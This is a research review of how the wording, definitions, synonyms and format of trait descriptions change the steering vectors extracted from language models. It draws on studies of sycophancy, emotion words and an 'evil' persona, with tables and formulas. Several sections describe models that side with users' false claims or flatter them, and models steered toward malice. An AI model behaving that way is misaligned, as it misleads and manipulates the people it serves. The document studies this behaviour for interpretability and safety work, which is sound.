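Braun measured steering by the gap between the model's logits (raw scores) for the answer that matches the behaviour and the answer that does not. On average, vectors from every prompt type shifted the gap in the intended direction, and no type was consistently best. Every type was also unreliable, shifting the gap the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of the test questions.

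The choice of behaviour affected steering much more than the choice of prompt type. For the six behaviours that were easiest to steer, the average shift was between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on the prompt type, and 9.5% to 22.5% of questions shifted the wrong way. For the six hardest, about half of the questions shifted the wrong way, and the average shift was negative for some prompt types. A behaviour that was easy to steer with one prompt type was usually easy to steer with the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types.

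The agreement is much weaker for individual questions, where correlations between prompt types varied widely and prompts containing only examples were negatively correlated with many of the others. Two vectors could therefore have the same average effect on narcissism but succeed on different questions. A developer who wants to stop a model from flattering users about medical decisions, for example, can't assume that vectors with equal averages are interchangeable.

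Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) describe the same comparison more briefly in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and conclude that the choice of prompt has a measurable but limited influence on steering. In the longer account, Braun goes further and attributes unreliable steering to the model's representation of the behaviour, "not the wording of the prompt". The experiment does not support that phrase, because each behaviour had only one instruction for each side. Braun varied whether the prompt had an instruction but never how the instruction was worded.

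The test format may also have favoured some of the vectors, because every test question had the answer filled in and nothing added, which matches one of the seven extraction types. The questions also had two fixed answers, so the results may not carry over to free text, where a trait direction has to change what the model writes over many sentences.

The cosines of 0.61 to 0.86 are the most useful figures for description wording, because those vectors shared their questions, answers and token position and differed only in the text before the question. Paraphrasing an instruction is a smaller change than replacing it with five examples, so paraphrases might well give higher cosines. But a paraphrase could also give a cosine below 0.61 in the trait pipeline. The answers here were filled in and identical across prompt types, which probably made the vectors more alike. In the trait pipeline,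 the model writes its own responses, and a new instruction can change those too.

### Paraphrased task descriptions

Researchers have reworded descriptions more directly in studies of task vectors, which represent a task the model should carry out. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* takes activations from "donor" prompts that describe a programming task and uses them to change what the model does on a "recipient" prompt. In the main experiments, the two prompts were so similar that the intervention might have transferred little more than the donor's exact words. The paper therefore adds conditions with different phrasings. In one, each donor used one of three phrasings at random and the recipient used a fourth. In another, the donor phrasing stayed fixed while the recipient's varied.

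The interventions mostly still worked, but less often than when a single phrasing was used throughout. Part of a vector built from one phrasing evidently remains useful under other phrasings, but another part seems not to. Rewording the recipient prompt could also have caused the drop, because it puts the model in a different state before the intervention.

A further condition averaged each donor over four phrasings. The paper suggests that averaging may suppress what is specific to a phrasing and leave a more reusable representation. The model of a shared part and a wording-specific part gives an idea of the possible gain. If vectors from different phrasings have a cosine of ρ with each other, the average of k of them has a cosine with the shared direction of

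√(ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k))

With ρ = 0.5, averaging four phrasings raises this cosine from 0.71 to 0.89. Real phrasings behave this way only if the parts specific to each one are unrelated, which may not be true of paraphrases written by a single language model.

*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* varies the prompt wording only when the vectors are applied. These vectors are meant to stop a model from judging an argument by how believable it sounds. The researchers computed them with the original prompt, then switched at random to other versions of the instruction at test time. Some versions were paraphrases by GPT-4.5, and others came from showing a model five input–output pairs and having it infer the instruction. On a Llama model with about a billion parameters, steering remained effective overall, although the best steering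 strength changed somewhat. This is reassuring for someone who already has a vector and expects users to phrase things differently, but the test does not show what vector a reworded extraction prompt would have produced.

Trait descriptions may drift in meaning more easily under paraphrase than programming and logic tasks do, because they lack a right answer that stays the same across most paraphrases. The only comparable result for a trait is a small one from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, whose "evil" vectors still steered the model when the form of the text changed from description to dialogue or narration.

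### Networks that turn a description into a vector

Researchers also train a second network that takes the description as input and outputs the steering vector. This method uses no prompt writer, sampled responses or subtraction, so any sensitivity to wording has to come from the trained network.

Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, built such a network from a copy of the model they wanted to steer, Gemma-2 with 2 or 9 billion parameters. The description passes through the copy's layers, and a small final component converts the last token's residual stream into a steering vector. They tried three versions. The simplest receives only the description, the next also receives the user's prompt, and the most elaborate receives the description and the steered model's activations on that prompt.

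Sun and colleagues add Δ to the model's residual stream and measure how much probability the steered model gives to a target response. They train the network to raise that probability while keeping the steered model frozen. GPT-4o-mini wrote the target responses to fit both the prompt and the description. The training set has about 16,000 descriptions, each paired with 72 prompts. The descriptions are labels for features found in Gemma-2, such as "references to Java interfaces and their implementations", so most concern the content of a text rather than a personality trait.

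Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replaced the single vector with a path through activation space. Their method, FLAS, moves the activation in N small steps:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, tₖ, c)

c is the description, tₖ marks how far along the path the activation is, T sets the strength, and v is a trained network that outputs the direction of each step. FLAS normally takes three steps. Because v depends on the current activation, different tokens move in different directions, and the average cosine between their total movements is only 0.29. FLAS trains on target responses too, with a penalty when different descriptions produce similar movements.

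Both groups tested their methods on descriptions not used in training. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the user's request, and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no steering | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
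| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, with the user's prompt | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, with the model's activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

Every version of HyperSteer did worse on unseen descriptions, while FLAS scored almost as well on them with the smaller model. An unseen description has both a new concept and new wording, whereas a paraphrase of a training description changes only the wording, so its score might be expected to fall between the two columns. If so, FLAS should handle paraphrases well, at least in terms of behaviour. Both methods improved on unseen descriptions as the number of training descriptions grew.

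Neither paper's main experiments include paraphrases, but both methods are probably somewhat sensitive to wording. Each concept in the training sets has only one description, so the networks are never directly trained to produce the same output for two wordings of a concept. FLAS also encodes the description with only the first two layers of the model, where the representation is probably still close to the individual words. Its penalty treats any two different descriptions as different concepts, so if the training set contains near-duplicates, the penalty pushes their movements apart. Removing the penalty would avoid this, but it lowers the score on unseen descriptions from 1.015 to 0.932.

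Sun and colleagues compared the vectors from their network, using ten unseen descriptions and 250 vectors for each. In the version that uses the model's activations, vectors for the same description were closely aligned across user prompts, but vectors for different descriptions were also somewhat similar. They attribute the similarity between descriptions to templates and linguistic structure that the prompts share. This similarity was much weaker in the description-only version.

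That simplest version would suit a paraphrase test. Once trained, it gives the same vector every time for the same text, so any difference between two paraphrases' vectors comes from their wording. Each paraphrase would take one pass through the network. The result would apply only to that trained network, since a network trained from another random start might respond differently to the same paraphrases.

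Yang and colleagues tested both methods on Gemma-2-2B by changing the language of the user's prompts, rather than the descriptions, from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. HyperSteer kept 57% of its overall improvement and FLAS kept 43%, while prompting with custom-written context kept all of its improvement. With HyperSteer, the model expressed the concept as strongly as before but wrote less fluently, whereas FLAS's gain in concept expression fell from 1.06 to 0.47. A high score on unseen English descriptions evidently does not guarantee robustness to other changes in the input.

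*SteerVLM* comes closest to a paraphrase test for a trained steering network. Its module steers a model that handles both images and text, and takes two prompts as input, one for the target behaviour and one for its converse. The researchers had a language model reword each of three prompt pairs five times. They measured how similar each rewording was to the original and scored the steering it produced, and the paper reports stable performance. This supports the claim that rewording the prompts has little effect on how well the module steers, though the test covered only three original pairs. Because the outcome was a steering score, the rewordings could still have moved the model's activations in different directions.

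## Synonyms and definitions that shift the meaning

A paraphrase should leave the trait unchanged, but a synonym or a new definition may change it. For example, accepting false claims is a different behaviour from flattering people, so a working extraction procedure should produce different vectors for the two, and a low cosine similarity between them would be correct. Sycophancy is a good test case because researchers have disagreed about what the word covers and have extracted separate directions for several of the behaviours it may include.

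### What the word "sycophancy" covers

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire for rating how sycophantic a chatbot is. They started from how five online dictionaries define "sycophancy" and related words. All five describe flattery or praise, but they differ on what else the word requires.

| Dictionary | For personal gain | Aimed at the powerful | Insincere |
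|---|---|---|---|
| Merriam-Webster | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Cambridge | Usually | Or at the rich | Yes |
| Collins | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Dictionary.com | Either self-seeking or servile | Not stated | Not stated |
| Oxford Learner's | Especially | Yes | Yes |

None of the five mentions agreeing with a false claim, which AI researchers most often study as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers, of which 44 covered models that contradict a correct answer to side with a user's error and only 12 covered praise for the user's abilities, character or work. A prompt writer that follows a dictionary would therefore probably write instructions about compliments, perhaps to an important person, while one that follows a typical AI paper would write about disputed facts.

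Rehani and colleagues used the dictionaries and earlier research to draw up nine preliminary facets: agreement, disagreement, uncritical evaluation, deference to authority, hedging, inauthenticity, obsequiousness, over-affiliation and excitement. They wrote 30 statements to cover them, then asked people to read a conversation and rate the chatbot on each statement. After three rounds with 877 people in total, they had eight statements in three groups, which they named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Correlations between the groups ranged from 0.27 to 0.62 in the second round, so people who rated a chatbot as obsequious also tended to rate it as uncritical or excited, but often did not.

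Two of the dictionaries require insincerity, but Rehani and colleagues removed the statements about sincerity and naturalness because their ratings had no consistent relation to the other ratings. A trait description that specifies insincere praise could have the same problem, since a judge model applying its rubric would have to find insincerity in the text of a single response.

Experts also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deferential language averaged 0.21. The choice of definition can reverse a model's ranking. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark of how easily models give in to factual rebuttals, but as the least on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of emotional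 validation and acceptance of the user's framing.

### Agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used the difference of means to extract directions for three behaviours. They defined sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim, genuine agreement as repeating a true one, and sycophantic praise as giving the user exaggerated compliments, whether or not the claim is true. They built nine datasets from arithmetic problems and simple facts, and varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

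In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. It fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction's cosine similarity with each agreement direction stayed below 0.2 at every layer. The effect of a definition can therefore depend on the layer. "Agrees with the user" and "agrees with the user's mistakes" might give nearly the same vector at layer 5 and very different ones at layer 25.

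Steering also separated the behaviours. On average across layers, the vector for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and the rate of the most affected other behaviour by 1.0. The praise vector changed praise by 9.3 points and the most affected other behaviour by 0.4. The separation was less clear in Llama-3.1-8B, where the praise vector changed praise by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviours by 7.9.

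Earlier researchers could still steer "sycophancy" with a single vector because, according to Vennemeyer and colleagues, a difference of means from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the mix. A vector from a broad description can therefore shift both agreement and praise, in proportions that depend on the examples.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a direction that captured agreement in general rather than sycophancy specifically. The researchers extracted it from casually worded prompts, under which the model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time, compared with 5% under neutral wording and 2% under expert wording. Steering against the direction also reduced the model's agreement with correct claims about hard facts, by 30% under neutral wording but only 3% under casual wording.

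The choice of opposite examples may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared each behaviour with all the others, so the opposite examples for sycophantic agreement included genuine agreement. If the opposite examples contain only disagreement, subtracting them cannot separate sycophantic agreement from agreement in general. A description of sycophantic agreement should therefore specify that the opposite character agrees with the user when the user is right.

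Two descriptions of praise, "flatters the user" and "overrates the user's work", could also give different directions. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of the user's contribution, while Vennemeyer and colleagues' examples include personal compliments such as "You are fantastic". Neither paper compares directions extracted from the two descriptions.

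### Different reasons for agreeing

A definition can also change why the model is supposed to agree. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, proposed that sycophancy is a sum of simpler trait directions. They took these from HEXACO, a personality model with six broad dimensions, each divided into narrower subtraits. One of their five recipes is

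v(sycophancy) ≈ v(flexibility) + v(liveliness) − v(fairness)

which should produce energetic flattery for social advantage. Another adds forgiveness and fearfulness and subtracts creativity, which should produce agreement out of fear of disapproval.

Their preliminary measurements give the idea limited support. In small Llama and Qwen models, the sycophancy vector had its highest cosine similarity with extraversion and a notable one with honesty-humility. It had little or no similarity to emotionality, although three of the five recipes include an emotionality subtrait. They suggest that modesty may amplify sycophancy, yet one of their recipes subtracts modesty. At that stage they had directions only for the six broad dimensions and had not steered with any combination, so the recipes were untested.

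The same three researchers then wrote personas for three hypothetical modes of sycophancy, each based on a combination of subtraits. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, defined the modes as follows:

| Mode | Reason for agreeing | Subtraits |
|---|---|---|
| Passive affiliative | Warmth and harmony | More gentle, flexible and dependent; less prudent |
| Strategic ingratiation | Approval and social reward | More flexible and lively; less sincere |
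| Defensive conflict-avoidant | Fear of backlash | More flexible and anxious; less prudent |

They put each persona in the system prompt of Gemma-2-9B-it and gave the model 948 situations with social pressure to agree, such as a manager asking for approval of misleading results. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. To remove the situation's own contribution, they subtracted the activation for the same situation under a baseline persona, a "thoughtful and balanced person" who answers honestly.

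At layer 18, the average vectors for the affiliative and conflict-avoidant modes had a cosine of 0.87, compared with 0.75 for affiliative and ingratiating, and 0.63 for ingratiating and conflict-avoidant. The researchers also summarised each mode's variation across situations with 50 dimensions and counted how many closely matched those of another mode. For the same three pairs, 17, 13 and 8 dimensions matched closely, in that order.

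The best-matched dimensions pointed almost the same way in all three modes and accounted for about 40% of the variation. Jain and colleagues interpret them as a general shift into sycophancy, which an ordinary sycophancy vector would capture. Most of the difference between modes was in dimensions that matched only partly, with cosines between 0.75 and 0.90.

Subtracting a shared baseline creates some of this similarity. If the activations a, b and c are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between a − c and b − c is still 0.5, because both contain −c. A cosine of 0.63 is therefore only moderately above what a shared baseline can produce by itself. The same effect occurs in the standard pipeline whenever two descriptions lead to similar opposite responses.

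Jain and colleagues also found that the mode nearest the baseline depended on whether they compared activations or written answers. In the layer 18 activations, the nearest mode was conflict-avoidant for 84.7% of situations and ingratiating for 6.8%. When they compared the written answers using a sentence-embedding model, it was ingratiating for 54.2% and conflict-avoidant for 20.8%. They conclude that the model processes these situations in a conflict-avoidant way by default but answers in a socially engaged style.

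The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. The baseline was a written persona, so another neutral wording might have had a different nearest mode. The text similarities were also close together, at 0.65 for ingratiating, 0.63 for affiliative and 0.61 for conflict-avoidant. A judge model scored the baseline answers at only 0.14 for flattery on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.82 for the ingratiating ones. Even so, the result is a reason for caution when choosing between descriptions, because the one whose responses read most like a model's usual behaviour may not be the one whose activations are closest to it.

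The personas' wording probably accounts for part of the mode vectors. A classifier identified the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards, but each mode had one fixed system prompt, so the classifier could have learned to detect the prompts instead. Jain and colleagues therefore wrote 80 scenarios without personas, using situations meant to bring out each mode. A new classifier identified the modes in these with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18, but it may have detected the situations instead, since only the conflict-avoidant scenarios involved a hostile person. The mode directions extracted with personas had cosine similarities of just 0.08 to 0.12 with those extracted without them.

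### How far a change of facet can turn the vector

These cosines give a rough idea of how much a new definition could change a direction. In the earlier example, 20% of researcher A's trait-side responses flattered the user and the rest agreed with a false claim, while 70% of researcher B's flattered. Let f₁ be the direction for false agreement and f₂ the direction for flattery, each measured against its own opposite. If the opposite sides have the same proportions, then

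v_A = 0.8f₁ + 0.2f₂  and  v_B = 0.3f₁ + 0.7f₂

If f₁ and f₂ have equal length and a cosine of c, the cosine between the researchers' vectors is

cos(v_A, v_B) = (0.38 + 0.62c) / √((0.68 + 0.32c)(0.58 + 0.42c))

Vennemeyer and colleagues found cosines below 0.2 between praise and agreement. With c between 0 and 0.2, the formula gives 0.61 to 0.72, even without sampling noise. Jain and colleagues found cosines of 0.63 to 0.87 between modes, for which the formula gives 0.89 to 0.97. A cosine of 0.7 between two definitions of sycophancy could therefore come entirely from a different balance of agreement and praise. If the definitions differed only in the reason for agreeing, 0.7 would be harder to explain this way.

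### Single adjectives and close synonyms

Changing one adjective in a fixed template is a simpler test than rewriting a definition. Huang, Saxena and Zhao (2025), in *Shaping Personality of Large Language Models*, filled the template "Act like an extremely [adjective] person" with an adjective and then with its antonym. They had Mistral-7B complete 582 sentence openings under each prompt and extracted a vector from the differences. They then averaged the vectors for all the adjectives in the same Big Five dimension.

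Huang and colleagues do not report cosines between the adjectives, but one result suggests that the choice of adjectives matters. Their openness vector, built from words such as "intelligent", "aesthetic" and "creative", hardly changed the model's openness score, and the extraversion vector changed that score more. The openness adjectives may have pointed in such different directions that their average represented none of them well. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) instead learned Big Five directions from questionnaire items and then projected adjectives onto them. The directions cleanly separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each dimension, but words like "kind" and "generous" can fall on the same side even if their own vectors differ a good deal.

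Cosines between near-synonyms are available for emotion words from *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026), which extracted vectors for 171 of them from Gemma-2-27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 stories for each word, using the same 100 topics and changing only the emotion word in the prompt. Each word's vector is Gemma's average activation over that word's stories minus the average over all 171 words. The stories were not supposed to name their emotion, and none of the 300 that Hollowell checked by hand did.

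*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports much lower cosines for closely related emotions. Its vectors are the weights of a classifier that tells ten emotions apart.

| Pair | Cosine | Type of vector | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid, scared | 0.987 | Difference of means | Hollowell |
| Joyful, happy | 0.977 | Difference of means | Hollowell |
| Compassionate, empathetic | 0.965 | Difference of means | Hollowell |
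| Afraid, terrified | 0.446 | Classifier weights | *From Encoding to Generation* |
| Angry, furious | 0.411 | Classifier weights | *From Encoding to Generation* |
| Anxious, afraid | 0.079 | Classifier weights | *From Encoding to Generation* |

The type of vector probably explains much of the gap. To tell "afraid" from "terrified", a classifier has to use what differs between them and ignore what they share, whereas a difference of means keeps the shared part. The models also differ, and "terrified" is stronger than "afraid", while "scared" means nearly the same as "afraid". The lower figures also deserve some caution because the paper still has a placeholder in place of another result.

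Hollowell's cosines are the closest available evidence on synonyms, since only one word in the story prompt changed. They are far higher than the cosines between emotions in general. Two axes account for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance among the 171 vectors, so a typical pair has a cosine of at least about 0.3 in absolute value if the vectors have similar lengths. The synonyms' cosines also exceed the 0.75 that Feng and colleagues found for "calm" and "dependable".

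A trait pipeline may still be more sensitive to synonyms than Hollowell's method was. Hollowell compared every emotion with the same overall average, but a new trait word can also change the opposite that the trait is compared with. Gemma also processed stories written by another model, so the word could not affect Gemma's own behavior.

### Words that prevent extraction

Extraction fails for some words in some models. For example, gpt-oss-20b refused to act on system prompts containing "evil", which left no vector to compare. Zeng and colleagues tested the same 19 general traits, including "evil", on Qwen3-8B, and extraction succeeded for all of them. A researcher comparing "evil" with a synonym in gpt-oss-20b cannot compute a cosine and should report the vector as missing.

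Partial refusal is harder to notice than complete refusal. If a word makes the model refuse the most extreme requests but accept milder ones, the average includes only mild responses. The resulting vector represents a weaker trait than the one described, so researchers should report the share of responses that pass the filter with every vector.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* describes a similar problem in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Giving the model only the trait word suppressed its answers for negative traits, so the researchers added a fictional character known for the trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning". For 220 traits, they compared the similarities between the model's trait directions with the similarities between traits in human ratings of fictional characters. The correlation was 0.635 with the trait word alone and 0.775 with the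 character added. Even a usable direction from the trait word alone may therefore match the human sense of the trait less closely.

### A test for meaning shift

If two descriptions give different directions, sorting the responses by facet can help show why. Researchers A and B would pool their surviving responses, hide which description each came from, and have people or a judge model label each one as false agreement, flattery or another facet. For each facet f, let p_A(f) and p_B(f) be its share of each researcher's trait-side responses, and m_A(f) and m_B(f) the average activations of those responses. A bar marks the mean of the two researchers' values. The difference between their trait-side averages then splits exactly into two parts:

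mean_B − mean_A = Σ [p_B(f) − p_A(f)] · m̄(f) + Σ p̄(f) · [m_B(f) − m_A(f)]

The first sum is the shift in meaning, or the change due to a different mix of facets. The second is the change within facets, as when A's flattering responses have different activations from B's. The opposite side needs the same calculation, with facets such as correcting a fact and withholding a compliment.

A simpler version is to draw the same number of responses for each facet from A and B, recompute both vectors and see whether the cosine between them rises. The new cosine needs to be compared with the cosine between repeat extractions from an unchanged description, using the same number of responses. The table shows three possible outcomes with invented figures.

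| Same description, repeated | A and B, all responses | A and B, facets matched | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 | Shift in meaning |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.72 | An effect of wording that the facets miss |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Instability |

The labels should describe behaviour that is visible in the text. Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to identify which of five personas had produced each response, and it was right 57.8% of the time. For the conflict-avoidant persona, it was right only 18.7% of the time, slightly below chance. But the judge's ratings of flattery differed clearly between the ingratiating and conflict-avoidant responses.

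Human sorters also have trouble with broad labels. In Ye and colleagues' survey, a single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.184, while the average of all 106 experts' ratings had a reliability of 0.960. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.8 would take the average of about 18 experts. It should take far fewer people to answer "Does this response praise the user?" reliably than "Is this response sycophantic?"

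Facets can also appear to explain a change by chance, because activations have thousands of dimensions and there are few responses. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts when a model will abandon a correct answer under pressure. In a pilot with 52 responses to 13 questions, a difference of means scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance, but it scored only 0.53 on questions left out of the calculation.

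Their safeguards would also suit the facet test. A and B can compute the facet averages on half of the questions and use them to predict the change on the other half. They can also shuffle the facet labels within each description and repeat the calculation to see how much of the change meaningless labels would explain. As a positive control, they can run the test on one description that mentions only flattery and another that mentions only false agreement. The facets should explain most of the change in that case.

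If matching the facets leaves the cosine low but repeat extractions agree well, the instructions left in the context may be causing the difference. A and B can check this by rerunning the same responses through the model without the system prompts. If the two vectors become similar, the text of the instructions caused the difference. If not, the responses probably differ in some way that the sorters had no label for.

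## Length, added examples and the form of the description

Descriptions of the same trait can differ in how much they specify. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define "evil" in 13 words, as "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, or cause suffering to humans out of malice". To generate example stories for the trait, they used a definition of about 60 words, which adds that evil entities use deception and cruelty as tools, enjoy human pain and put tormenting people above every other goal.

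The extra detail narrows the trait. Zeng and colleagues use a question about finding a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues use a version of it. A person who quietly keeps the money fits Zeng and colleagues' definition, which covers harmful or deceptive outcomes pursued "when given the opportunity". That person hardly fits the 60-word definition, because the motive is greed rather than torment. A judge could therefore include different responses in the average depending on which definition it applies.

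A longer description can also specify what the trait is compared with. Zeng and colleagues' inventory defines the low end of "evil" as declining harmful requests and putting the user's safety first. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the opposite character as a natural helper with a strong ethical compass. Subtracting cautious refusals from evil answers may well give a different vector than subtracting helpful advice.

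The vector can also pick up the topic and style of added text. If the trait-side examples are all set in offices and the opposite ones in families, the vector will partly represent offices. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' dialogue examples avoid much of this problem because both sides start from the same lines, such as an opening involving a friend who has been told a secret at work, and only the replies differ. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) applies the same idea to single sentences, with 200 pairs for each Big Five trait, matched for length, topic and syntax.

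### Three ways to convey "evil"

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also ran the fullest experiment on the form of a description. They extracted "evil" from the OLMo-3-7B checkpoint at the end of pretraining. A model at that stage has not learned to follow system prompts, so they conveyed the trait through text for the model to continue, in one of three forms. They tested only "evil" because the extra prompts took a lot of human work and this trait was the easiest to steer.

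| Form | Text the model continues | Source of the text | Responses passing the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | A character sketch of Alex, then a situation such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet" | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% |
| Dialogue | Example conversations with Alex's replies, then a new one that stops before Alex's turn | GPT-5.1, edited by hand | 14% |
| Narration | Example stories, then a neutral scenario | An uncensored Llama-3-8B, edited by hand | 28% |

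They used the uncensored model for the stories because leading models routinely refused to write them.

The three vectors pointed in clearly different directions, with every pairwise cosine below 0.5. When the two vectors also came from different judges, the cosine was 0.48 between description and narration, 0.47 between description and dialogue, and 0.43 between dialogue and narration.

Part of the gap is noise, because few responses passed the filter. If each form started from 100 generations, as in the paper's main experiments, about 72, 28 and 14 responses were left. With the spread ratio of 5 from the earlier worked example, repeat extractions with the same form would have cosines of about 0.88, 0.74 and 0.58. Correcting for this noise raises the cosines between forms to 0.60–0.66. So the directions probably do differ between forms, but by less than the raw cosines imply.

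Moskvoretskii and colleagues then steered with each vector and tested it in all three forms. They also tested a combined vector, made by pooling the surviving responses from every form, and repeated the comparison on Apertus-8B, another open model. The table gives the average steering effect in points on the 100-point evil scale, with the standard deviation across answers. Unsteered OLMo answers scored between 1.3 and 1.9.

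| Model | Vector from | Tested on description | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Description | 11.2 ± 26.5 | 21.5 ± 31.2 | 6.7 ± 22.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Dialogue | 8.8 ± 26.1 | 18.8 ± 29.3 | 3.7 ± 18.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Narration | 7.7 ± 21.8 | 25.5 ± 35.2 | 5.8 ± 19.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Combined | 9.0 ± 24.9 | 20.1 ± 28.7 | 8.3 ± 25.7 |
| Apertus-8B | Description | 25.9 ± 32.0 | 14.5 ± 25.3 | 14.8 ± 28.0 |
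| Apertus-8B | Dialogue | 12.7 ± 25.4 | 18.6 ± 26.4 | 5.3 ± 17.0 |
| Apertus-8B | Narration | 23.0 ± 29.9 | 11.1 ± 22.1 | 21.3 ± 28.7 |
| Apertus-8B | Combined | 21.2 ± 31.6 | 15.6 ± 25.4 | 16.5 ± 28.5 |

In OLMo, every vector raised the evil score in every form, and only the dialogue vector's effect on narration was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). The average increases are small relative to their standard deviations, which suggests that steering changed a few answers a lot and left most unchanged. One increase averaged 11.2 points with a standard deviation of 26.5, which would happen if about 15% of answers rose by 74 points and the rest did not change.

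This spread also makes it hard to rank the vectors. On OLMo's description tests, the description vector scored 3.5 points higher than the narration vector. With 200 answers for each, the standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points, and probably larger because ten answers share each prompt. The ranking depends on the judge too. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the filtering and scoring, the dialogue vector went from the lowest average of the four to the highest.

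OLMo's answers were less coherent with the description vector, averaging 56.0 out of 100, compared with 70.7 for dialogue and 71.6 for narration. The description vector's slightly higher evil scores may reflect stronger steering, and a comparison at equal coherence could rank the vectors differently.

Apertus vectors worked better in the form of text they came from than in other forms, but OLMo vectors did not. OLMo vectors averaged 11.9 points in their own form and 12.3 in the others. Apertus vectors, whose pairwise cosines were also below 0.5, averaged 21.9 and 13.6. Part of each Apertus vector therefore seems to be useful mainly in the kind of text it came from.

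The vector from the pooled responses had about the same average effect as the description vector in both models, although it had the best result on OLMo's narration tests. One reason for the similarity may be that description supplied most of the pooled responses. If the forms started with equal numbers of generations, about 63% of the responses came from description and only 12% from dialogue. Averaging the three forms' vectors instead would give each form equal weight.

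Moskvoretskii and colleagues also varied the number of example stories in the narration prompt from one to five and found that two to five worked better than one. This suggests that a single story is a risky basis for a vector. They give no scores or cosines for the comparison, so it is unclear how far the direction moves when a researcher adds another story.

The main experiment does not isolate the effect of examples. Dialogue and narration included examples and description did not, but the forms also differed in the kind of text the model wrote, in which model drafted the prompts and in tone. The story prompts specified plain, everyday language without metaphors, while one character sketch compares Alex's actions to moves on a chessboard. Any of these differences could have changed the vector's direction.

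### Which kinds of evil each form brought out

To see whether the vectors produced different versions of the trait, the researchers had GPT-4.1 label the steered answers that scored above 50 for evil. The labels came from psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: instrumental evil (harm as a means to an end), threatened egotism (attacks in response to a challenge), idealism (harm justified by moral beliefs), and sadism (harm for pleasure).

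Instrumental evil was the most common facet with every OLMo vector. The description vector brought out more threatened egotism, while the dialogue vector brought out more idealism and very little sadism. In Apertus, however, the dialogue vector brought out more sadism and more threatened egotism. The effect of dialogue on sadism evidently depends on the model.

The content of the prompts may matter more than their form. The published character sketch of the evil Alex includes satisfaction in other people's pain, which is sadism. In the published dialogue examples, Alex recommends using a secret to make someone feel guilty and keeping a colleague nervous so that they try harder to please. In these replies, cruelty is a means to an end. If the rest of the prompts follow this pattern, it could explain why sadism was rare with OLMo's dialogue vector, but not why Apertus differed.

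The labels are also less reliable for two of the four facets, idealism and threatened egotism. In a check against human labels, GPT-4.1 identified all six cases of sadism but only four of seven cases of idealism. The check included just two cases of threatened egotism, and GPT-4.1 identified both but had one false positive.

### Description formats in use

Published descriptions range from just the trait's name to separate definitions of both ends of the trait. Less specific descriptions leave more for the prompt writer to supply.

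| Format | Used by | What it fixes | What it leaves to the prompt writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | Lu and colleagues, for roles | The role | The meaning and all five system prompts |
| One-line definition | Moskvoretskii and colleagues | The main behaviour | The opposite and the balance of facets |
| Definition with a "Low:" clause | Zeng and colleagues | Both ends of the trait | Concrete instructions and their intensity |
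| Separate definition for each pole | Feng and colleagues | Each end as a trait of its own | The opposite prompt in each pair |

When the description is only a name, the prompt writer's understanding of the word determines what the prompts describe. Lu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write the system prompts for 275 roles, such as "oracle" and "gamer". They subtracted the average over all roles, so they did not need an opposite for each one. This removes the variation that comes from choosing an opposite, but it makes every vector depend on which other roles are in the list.

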